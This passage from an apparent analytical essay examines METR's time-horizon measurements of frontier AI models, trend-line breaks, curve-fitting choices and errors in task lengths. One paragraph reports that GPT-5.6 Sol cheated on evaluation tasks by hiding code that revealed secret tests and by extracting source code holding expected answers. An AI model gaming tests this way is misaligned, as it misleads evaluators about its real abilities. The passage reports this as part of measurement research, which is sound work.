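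Extending the January trend line to the release date of Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of 6.2 hours. The model's measured horizon is 1.9 times as long, or up to 2.4 times without the March correction, which lowered the model's horizon but not the older figures the line is based on. However, the uncertainty interval for the model's horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes 6.2 hours. The top of that interval mostly reflects the shape of the fitted curve, because the longest task in the set would take a person no more than 30 hours.

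Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks suggest a very capable model. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set with an estimated length above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. That would be surprisingly good for a model with a true horizon of five hours, unless those tasks are easier than their estimated lengths suggest.

Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 was a smaller step. One reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post arguing that horizons were now growing tenfold a year, noticed that the model's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The 80% horizon rose from 24 minutes for o3 to 55 minutes for GPT-5.2, doubling about every 200 days. At that pace it would have reached 67 minutes by February 2026, and METR measured 70 for Opus 4.6. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was an ordinary release on a trend about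 as fast as the earlier one, in which horizons doubled every seven months.

As with Opus 4.5, the two horizons diverge because the success curve is flat, with a β of about 0.6. METR tested whether such differences in slope improve predictions by fitting the curves with one family of tasks left out at a time and checking them against the held-out results. A model that gave every AI system the same slope predicted best, which suggests that much of the variation in β is noise, at least with so few tasks. With a common slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours and its 80% horizon is about an hour and a half. A few public research tasks also account for a good part of its lead.

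The next releases from other companies scored on or below the trend line. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its task horizon at about 6.5 hours, almost exactly on the line. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both came in just under six hours, somewhat below it. If a training method that any company could use had shifted the whole frontier in February, we would expect at least one of these models to show a similar gain. Anthropic's next model scored even higher than Opus 4.6. Without that result, I would think Opus 4.6 was a good model with a lucky score.

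### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

By spring the measurement was becoming unreliable. The table compares three models from 2026 with the same January trend line, this time using horizons from METR's corrected analysis.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval | Trend line (hours) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
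| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 8.6 | at least 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 2026 | 11.3 | 5–40 | 13 | 0.86 |

METR reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers its task set unreliable beyond that point. A horizon of exactly 16 hours would be 1.3 times that of Opus 4.6, which came two months earlier. That is the growth a 4.3-month doubling time predicts, so it would mean no jump. A horizon of 55 hours, the top of METR's interval, would be 4.6 times that of Opus 4.6 and the largest jump since GPT-4.

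Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is more informative, because it falls at a length where the task set still has plenty of tasks. METR put it at 3 hours 6 minutes, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 1 hour 30 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous best. That is more than twice the roughly 82 minutes that the slow 80% trend, which fitted Opus 4.6 well, would have reached by April.

Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours and 80% horizon of 3.1 hours imply a slope (β) of 0.84, the same as the common slope that METR's test favored, so an unusually flat curve did not inflate its 50% horizon. If we give Opus 4.6 the common slope too, Mythos Preview leads it by about 1.9 times on both horizons, compared with the 1.4 times expected from two months of growth at 4.3 months per doubling. On this reading, the large step came with Mythos Preview in April, and Opus 4.6's step in February was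 smaller than it looked. That makes Mythos Preview the strongest candidate for a real jump since 2023, but the case is far from secure because METR found that reasonable changes to the fitted curve can double a recent model's 80% horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. These estimates put the model slightly below the trend line, at five times the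 trend value, and at more than 20 times the trend value, respectively.

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a judgment that assumes the trend can't count as evidence that releases follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore provides almost no evidence about whether growth was smooth in mid-2026. The 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November doesn't extend this series either, because it comes from the harder TH2 tasks.

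### Errors that models share

The interval around a single model's horizon shows how much that horizon might differ with other tasks. A jump depends on the ratio between two models' horizons, and part of the error cancels out of that ratio because all the models attempt the same tasks. ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. This would shift the whole chart without changing the residuals.

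The size of the benefit depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Suppose each horizon has a standard error of σ doublings and the correlation is ρ. The standard error of the ratio is then

σ·√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ at half a doubling, each model's 95% interval extends about a factor of two either way. If the errors for two models were independent, the interval for the ratio of their horizons would extend a factor of 2.7 either way. That factor falls to two if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.5 if the correlation is 0.8. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals don't include this correlation. Kwa described the error bars on comparisons as only "a bit smaller", which suggests a moderate correlation.

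In the table of records, the trend line falls inside a model's interval too easily, because the interval includes errors that would have moved the line as well. o3 may therefore have been above trend, as Kwa and colleagues found when they tested it against the long-run line. But these shared errors cancel least for the newest model. Older models fail nearly all of the few longest tasks whether or not METR has their lengths right, so errors in those lengths affect only the new record-holder's horizon.

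Some errors don't cancel at all when two models are compared. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same TH1 tasks under both the old and new systems. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 1.3 times as long as o3's under the old software and 2.1 times as long under the new. Chance differences between runs probably explain much of this change, but they still affect the measured gap between the models.

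That is why METR discounts gaps of 10% or 20% between models. At 131 days per doubling, a 10% lead equals 18 days of progress and a 20% lead about five weeks, and a rerun can reverse either. In the autumn of 2025, tdko reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread on METR's results, that Sonnet 4.5 had scored 1 hour 53 minutes, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5. One reader took this as support for an earlier prediction that exponential growth would soon level off. The gap was 16%, and METR's later measurement of Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks, 2 hours 44 minutes, would have put it ahead. Within two months Opus 4.5 had come out, and people who read its result in the same way were talking of a jump.

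### Late, missing and unreleased models

The size of the jumps also depends on which models METR measures, because leaving out a record-holder merges two steps into one larger step. After o1, the record rose by a factor of 1.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then by 2.0 with o3. If METR had not measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table would show a single step from o1 to o3 that more than tripled the record in about four months.

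METR evaluates the releases it considers notable, as capacity allows, and prioritizes results that companies or others use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. That leaves gaps, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and even an evaluation does not always produce a horizon. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, far too few for a success curve. The tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments.

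Publication can also lag well behind release. A full evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which in theory take a day. In practice, METR needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repair and several reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR evaluated o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in partnership with OpenAI and published their horizons at about the same time as the models were released. The horizon for Opus 4.6 came two weeks after release, Opus 4.5 nearly four, GPT-5.2 eight and Gemini 3 Pro eleven. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluation reports between Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although METR kept adding horizons to its chart in those months.

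At 131 days per doubling, the trend line rises 50% in eleven weeks, so people who judge the pace from the latest published result will tend to see a slowdown while METR is still measuring newer models. They will then tend to see a burst of progress when several results are published together, as happened in early February 2026. Plotting models by release date, as METR does, removes this effect once the results are available.

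But the release date is a business decision. METR publishes a horizon only after the model is public, and a company may finish a model and then spend weeks or months testing it, cutting its running costs or waiting for a competitor. A two-month delay moves the model two months later on the chart, which lowers its residual by a factor of 1.4 at 4.3 months per doubling. Releasing two months earlier than usual raises it by the same factor. Six of the 13 residuals in the table of records are within that range, so differences in timing alone could account for them. Gradual internal progress will also look like a jump if a company holds back one model and releases only its successor, and a sudden breakthrough will look like steady progress if the company releases it in stages.

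## Tests of one straight line against a break or a curve

A line with a break always fits the data at least as well as a single straight line, because it becomes a straight line when both halves have the same slope. Curves that can bend have the same advantage. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that growth changed, and with only a dozen or two frontier releases, a flexible curve can fit the noise. To guard against this, analysts penalize each extra parameter, or fit each curve to the early releases and check how well it predicts the later ones. A trend that became faster around 2024 does better than one straight line on both tests, but neither test shows whether the change was a break or a gradual bend.

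### Charging for extra parameters

The most common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of releases, RSS is the sum of their squared distances from the fitted curve, and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. A straight line has two parameters, while a line with one break has four: a starting height, two slopes and the date of the break. With 17 releases, the two extra parameters add 5.7 points to the score, so the break improves the score only if it cuts RSS by at least 28%. With 11 releases, the cut must be at least 35%.

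Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, ran this test on the 17 models that set records on its Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The straight line had a BIC of 50.4 and the broken line 47.0, which corresponds to a 42% lower squared error for the broken line. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

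If the straight and broken lines were equally likely to begin with, a difference of that size makes the broken line between five and six times as probable as the straight one. This is decent evidence, but it somewhat overstates the case for a break, because Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the best, and BIC counts that search as one ordinary parameter. When Epoch resampled the models, the 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

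METR's time horizons gave a similar result, with a less certain date. Epoch's fit put the break in October 2024 and the speed-up at 40%. In a separate analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, a broken line also had a better BIC than a straight one, even when the poster repeatedly deleted a random fifth of the models. Half of those refits put the break between late February and early May 2024, but one in 20 put it at the start of 2023 or earlier. Korenblit, a data science student, also found a break in early 2024, using a fuller statistical model of the task results. In a weighted combination of the broken and straight lines, the broken one got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

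### How a jump and a break can pass for a gradual bend

Suppose the frontier horizon starts at one minute and doubles every six months for two years. A new training method then adds half a doubling at once, and the horizon doubles every four months after that. A new model comes out every six months. The table compares these horizons with a smooth curve, the quadratic in time that best fits the logarithm of the horizon.

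| Month | Jump and break (minutes) | Smooth curve (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 16 | 21 |
| 30 | 64 | 55 |
| 36 | 181 | 156 |
| 42 | 512 | 483 |
| 48 | 1,448 | 1,625 |

The smooth curve's doubling time shrinks from seven months at the start to 3.3 months at the end, with no jump or break. The curve stays within 30% of the true horizon, while real releases typically differ from METR's trend line by a factor of about 1.6. With that much scatter, nine releases are too few to distinguish the two histories.

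The smooth curve and the broken line differ much more in their forecasts than in their fit to the models released so far. A year after the last release, the smooth curve gives a horizon twice as long as the broken line does, and after two years, five times as long.

### Predicting models the curve has not seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used prediction instead of a penalty. It covered four measures of progress:

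- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from competition and research-level problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems

For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves. In the table, t is time and y is the index score or the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line again means exponential growth in the horizon.

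| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | stays constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | can jump and change slope |
| Piecewise line | straight, with a break if BIC favours it | can change at one date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
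| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | grows exponentially itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

The test repeats what a forecaster would have done at the time. Epoch fitted all eight curves to the models released up to some date and measured each curve's error on the later models. It then added the next release and repeated the process. The first cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons and between June 2024 and January 2025 for the other measures, so that every curve had at least four or five points. Epoch had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. A shorter period would hardly test a forecast, and a longer one would leave too little data to check it against.

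The choice of which models to include can also make progress appear to speed up, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two used the best score available on each day, either holding it flat until the next record or drawing a straight line between records. Drawing a line prevents a period with many releases from looking like a period of faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

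Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, time horizons and mathematics. Across those three, separating reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This is a level shift combined with a slope break, which is hard to tell from a smooth bend. Epoch found that several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure alone. It counted a curve as close to the best if it overtook the winner in at least 5% of trials that each left out one model or one block of days. Because so many curves passed, Epoch would not give a precise growth rate.

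Overlap between the six-month forecasts also weakens the test. A single fast stretch in 2025 counts many times, and the whole period contains only about four separate half-years. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because nobody forecasting in January 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models that didn't exist yet.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch suggested that companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real break.

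The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch warned that other work may not have sped up as much. This overlap in subject matter also makes the measures less independent than they look. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the shared speed-up in 2024 may come from a shared flaw in measurement, since people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. For time horizons, the flaw may be in how task difficulty relates to length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from two to 30 minutes, and frontier models' horizons crossed that range mostly in 2024.

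### How much reasoning models explain

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. Most fitted breaks fall several months earlier, in the spring, which seems to be evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused the speed-up.

Part of this mismatch arises because the usual broken line has two halves that must meet, so it cannot show a gap between them. Epoch AI updated its analysis with data up to September 2026 and found that record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index, compared with six for the other models. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 points and the other line at 132.6. This gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the slower rate. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the other line in early February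 2024. A fit that forces the halves to meet would therefore put the break around then, even if nothing had changed until o1-preview came out.

But non-reasoning models had begun to improve faster before September. GPT-4 scored 126.2 points in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the next model to set a record, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The rate of six points a year averages a period of almost no progress with one of progress nearly as fast as that of the reasoning models. METR's horizons show the same lull, then a rise from six minutes to 20 in the five months between GPT-4o and the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. Some LessWrong readers suspected that Anthropic had already been using reinforcement learning to improve Claude's coding, before anyone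 trained models to write out long chains of reasoning.

A fairer test compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same months. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 points and the best new non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Two DeepSeek models are an even closer match, because the company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, or about a year of progress at the old rate.

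The gain in time horizon was much smaller. METR's TH1 estimates were 18 minutes for V3 and 27 minutes for R1, a little over half a doubling, or about four months of growth at the old pace. Both estimates have wide intervals, and one pair of models can't show how large the jump was across the industry. Still, the comparison suggests that reasoning training produced a large jump on ordinary benchmarks but only a modest one on agent tasks, where most of the speed-up came from faster growth afterward.

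Epoch warned that "reasoning" is an imperfect label. Within a few months, companies began training models to reason at length, did much more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer each question. In its update, Epoch also counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 on, the split separates models only by date. Any other change that made models improve faster would also raise the slope of the reasoning line.

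### Whether the faster pace can last

If reinforcement learning drove the speed-up, the speed-up may also end. The LessWrong post that put the growth of time horizons at tenfold a year forecast that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly because they started with so little of it. If it uses 1% of the computing power for training a model, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third makes the total more than five times larger. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total computing power for training.

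On this view, the doubling time would return to about seven months, but the gains would remain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leave the horizon about ten times longer than two years at the old pace, so the result would be a level shift spread over two years. The post also allowed that growth could instead accelerate further if AI models become useful enough to speed up AI research.

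One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun. They read METR's 80% horizons as showing stagnation after GPT-4, a steep rise while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the old slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 fitted that description, but two months later Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was more than twice what the slower trend implied.

Epoch's index had not slowed by the middle of 2026 either. The record rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of just under 15 points a year in both periods. Every record-setting reasoning model was within 2.2 points, or about two months of progress, of the straight line. No model beat Claude Fable 5 before Epoch's data ended on September 1, but a pause of that length is little evidence of a slowdown. The record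 rose by only 0.3 points between August and mid-November 2025, and then it caught up with the line.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data are just as consistent with a plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

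The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted shows why fit alone is a poor guide. They measured errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm, so a 10% miss on a model with a two-hour horizon counts thousands of times more than a 10% miss on one with a two-minute horizon. As a result, the fit depended almost entirely on the newest few models. This kind of S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling. METR's horizons on those tasks were about an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025 and two and a quarter hours for GPT-5 in August, so a curve that is steepest between those dates must have a ceiling between three and four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, and later models scored far higher.

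Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better as an idea. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. If one technology takes off just as another levels off, the product can keep growing roughly exponentially for a long time. They proved this for any number of evenly spaced technologies. A smooth trend on METR's chart could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and would last only as long as new ones kept arriving. They did not present this as a forecast, and considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

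### The case for superexponential growth

Kwa's argument from an infinite horizon may not show that the trend has to bend, because the present trend might simply not lead to an AI that can do everything people can.

The infinite horizon is also questionable. METR bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeed at it, and most people fail at very long tasks. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that doesn't mean other mathematicians could do it in that time. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten years might therefore match the best human experts without needing a longer horizon. And if an AI has even a tiny chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, its success rate will fall below 50% on long enough tasks, so its horizon will be finite.

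A more useful argument is that each doubling of the horizon may require fewer new skills than the one before. An agent that can do six-minute tasks but not one-hour tasks must lack some skills that only the longer tasks require, such as planning or noticing its own mistakes. There are probably many such skills between six minutes and an hour, and far fewer between one year and ten. If AI models acquire skills at a steady rate, each doubling should then take less time than the last. This speedup would begin well before an AI matches people at everything, so it could affect the trend within a few years.

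Critics of the argument doubt that the rate is steady. Skills needed for long projects may take much more computing power to learn, and there is less training data for them. Many skills also improve gradually rather than being gained all at once. A third argument for superexponential growth is that progress should speed up once models do a large part of AI research. This avoids the critics' objections because it doesn't depend on what the tasks are like. The timing of the bend in the curve would depend on how useful the models are to researchers rather than on the length of the tasks.

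A mild bend is easy to reconcile with METR's record. One such curve starts at GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019, reaches Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, and has each doubling take 5% less time than the last. Its doubling time falls from a little over eight months to 4.2 months, close to the 4.3 months METR found for releases since 2023. The curve gives 3.9 minutes for March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 3.5. It fits the lull that followed less well, giving 22 minutes for May 2024, when GPT-4o scored six. A single straight line between the same two end points fits even worse, giving about 40 minutes, while a line that breaks in early 2024 can follow the lull. If doublings kept shortening by 5%, the curve's time horizon would become infinite in late 2032.

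*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis of the individual task results, compared four shapes for how ability grows over time. All four fit the TH1.1 results about equally well. The table gives the average dates at which three of them reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches either horizon.

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
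|---|---|---|
| Exponential (straight line) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The choice of curve moves the estimated date of a one-month horizon by ten months, which is less than the uncertainty within any single curve, and the date of a 125-year horizon by more than two and a half years. The re-analysis found some evidence that the trend bends upwards, since the power law could have bent either way and bent upwards. But for a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by the starting assumptions.

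Kwa replied that TH1.1 leaves out models from 2019 to 2022, and guessed that an exponential and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. A refit that included the older models still did not distinguish between the four shapes, although there was a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that his low-confidence guess was that horizons were on a four-month trend that was "still just exponential". The 2025 releases give that guess some support, because METR had charted the trend before they came out. The first version of its chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models and showed a doubling time of about four months. METR added older models afterwards, and the four-month trend then predicted the 2025 releases much better than the seven-month one. Epoch's index does not measure task length, but it gained points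 at the same rate before and after GPT-5, so it also shows no sign that the trend has kept bending since reasoning models arrived.

The remaining uncertainty matters most to forecasts that assume shrinking doubling times, as the scenario AI 2027 did. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has a forecasting model with a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Kwa writes in a note for METR that there is little data for estimating this parameter, and that changing it can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

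## How noise and fitting choices move the estimates

The horizons behind all of these trend curves are estimates that depend on how METR fits its success curves and how well it knows the length of each task. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a note that month, METR considered other reasonable choices, and most of them shortened the newest horizons further. For Claude Opus 4.6, they usually lower the 50% horizon from 12 hours to between seven and nine. The doubling time is much less sensitive to these choices and rarely changes by more than a tenth.

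### From one horizon to the slope

An error shared by every horizon leaves the doubling time alone. An error in a single release does change the slope, most of all if the release is the first or last in the period. For n releases spread evenly over T years, an error of δ doublings in the newest one changes the slope by about

6δ/(nT) doublings per year

For example, 12 releases over three years might give a fitted doubling time of 131 days, or 2.8 doublings a year. If the newest release's measured horizon is twice its true value, δ is 1 and the slope is too high by 0.17 doublings a year. Without the error, the doubling time would have been 139 days. The same error makes that release look more than four months more advanced than it is.

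Errors that grow with task length distort the estimates more. If the measured horizons are accurate at the start of the three years but gradually rise to twice their true values by the end, the true doubling time is about 149 days.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

The fit should maximize the probability of an agent's results, but until March 3, 2026, METR's software maximized something slightly different:

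C·(log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The log-likelihood measures how probable the results are under the curve. The extra term is a regularization penalty, which statisticians use to keep parameters from taking extreme values when data are scarce. It pulled β toward zero, which flattened the success curve. METR now sets C to 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong agent and shortens that of a weak one. Because the fit still has to match the agent's overall pass rate, flattening lowers the predicted success on short tasks and raises it on long ones, with little change around a point somewhere in the middle of the task set. A strong agent passes more than half of the tasks at that point, so its curve falls to 50% among longer tasks, where flattening raises the curve. A weak agent's curve falls to 50% among shorter tasks, where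 flattening lowers it.

The table shows this for two hypothetical agents. The strong agent passes 70% of three-hour tasks regardless of slope, and the weak agent passes 30% of 15-minute tasks.

| Agent | Horizon | β = 0.60 | β = 0.54 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 12.3 hours | 14.4 hours | +17% |
| Strong | 80% | 73 minutes | 66 minutes | −10% |
| Weak | 50% | 3.7 minutes | 3.1 minutes | −15% |
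| Weak | 80% | 22 seconds | 14 seconds | −34% |

METR found the same pattern in the real results. The penalty had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. It had also lowered 80% horizons generally, with a larger effect for early models.

The mistake therefore also changed the trend's slope, but only slightly. Changes as large as those in the table would add 0.45 doublings to the gap between a weak model and a strong one. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are 7.7 doublings apart, so the slope would change by about 6%.

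### When an agent fails an easy task

The corrected fit is still very sensitive to a few surprising results. Each failure adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave that failure. The penalty is 0.7 when the predicted success rate is 50%, and 6.9, ten times as much, when it is 99.9%. A handful of failures on tasks that take people a minute or two can therefore outweigh many results on tasks that take several hours, flattening the fitted curve.

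Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and so do people, at a rate of perhaps one in 100 or 200 according to research METR mentions. To see how much this matters, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The slope β must have risen from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

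Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. An agent with a one-hour horizon fails many tasks that take four or eight hours, and those failures constrain the right-hand side of its curve. Opus 4.6 fails few tasks of any length, and the set contains nothing longer than 30 hours, so the right-hand side of its curve depends heavily on the slope set by the short tasks.

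So the 50% horizon can fall even when a model has really improved, and it can rise because the model made a few careless mistakes. For models this close to the top of the task set, a 25% change in the 50% horizon is hard to interpret without the underlying pass rates.

### Other curves through the same results

METR tried about ten other ways of turning the same passes and failures into a horizon. They included:

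- a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models, so that only h differs between them
- a logistic curve multiplied by 0.995, so that it never predicts more than 99.5% success
- a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than a logistic one
- a Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis, which treats failure as a kind of death during the task
- fits that minimize squared error, where a failure at a predicted 99.9% costs only four times as much as one at 50%
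- rolling averages and other smooth curves with no fixed formula

Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. For recent models, the alternative methods shortened 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened 80% horizons by up to 100%. Estimates for most older models changed less, because the task set has many tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

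In METR's test, a slope shared by all models predicted results on held-out tasks best. METR had tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. METR therefore gave every model the same slope. The old penalty had pulled the slopes towards zero, which has no such justification. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope beat METR's usual fit on 11 of them. The exception was a measure of the 50% horizon alone, with every task counting equally.

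If all models shared a slope, their 50% and 80% horizons would always differ by the same factor, so no release could raise one and lower the other, as Opus 4.5 did. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be about 1.3 times the January trend line's value instead of 1.9 times. The comparison is imperfect because the trend line was fitted to horizons estimated with separate slopes, but Opus 4.6's own slope clearly accounts for much of its lead over the line.

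METR has kept the separate slopes so far. In the note for METR, Kwa wrote that METR had not moved to more flexible curves because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, it had too few tasks to support many more parameters, and reproducing the results already takes about 300,000 logistic fits. The choice matters less for the trend. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical 2025 LessWrong post, pointed out that many different success curves still give exponential growth.

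### How well METR knows the length of a task

Every fit described so far treats the human time for each task as exact. METR measured the error in these times by comparing successful attempts at the same task with each other, and estimates with the times people later took. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. If METR estimates that a task takes 8 hours, the true length could easily be anywhere from 2 to 32 hours.

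Averaging reduces the error when METR has several completion times for a task. With four successful attempts, the factor of three shrinks to about 1.7. But for most of the longest tasks, METR has only estimates, which can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

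Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out among the tasks rated longest. A task can get a very high rating because it is very long or because someone overestimated it, so this group includes more than its share of overestimates. Suppose true task lengths are spread around one hour, with two thirds between eight minutes and 7.4 hours. If estimates are as noisy as METR found, tasks estimated at 16 hours take about nine hours on average. If the 16-hour figure were based on four successful attempts, the average would be more than 14 hours.

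This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. A model that can do nine-hour tasks gets credit for 16-hour ones, and there are no tasks longer than 16 hours for it to fail. Models with horizons of a few minutes gain little, because most of the tasks that determine their horizons are far shorter than that.

The 80% horizon moves the other way. Some tasks that look short are really long, and a model's failures on them make it seem unreliable at easy work. These errors in task length flatten the fitted success curve, so it falls to 80% at too short a task length.

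#### Shortening the longest tasks

As a simple check for overestimated task lengths, METR lowered every length above eight hours to eight. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, while older models' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less. Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't fully explain the long horizons. But the check doesn't correct a two-hour task that METR has listed at six hours, and it also shortens tasks that really take 20 hours.

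#### Adding noise in order to subtract it

METR's other approach, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), makes the data worse on purpose. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, with a wider spread for estimates than for times from several people, and fitted the horizons again. It did this with 200 altered copies of the data at each level of extra noise. If λ is the extra noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, the horizon changes roughly as

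horizon at λ = observed horizon · e^(kλ)

where k is a number fitted for each model. Setting λ to −1 then gives an estimate of the horizon with no noise at all. For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45, so doubling the noise lengthens the 50% horizon by 56% on average and removing it shortens the horizon by 36%.

The table gives the results for four of the curves. The unadjusted figures follow from the percentage changes that METR reported.

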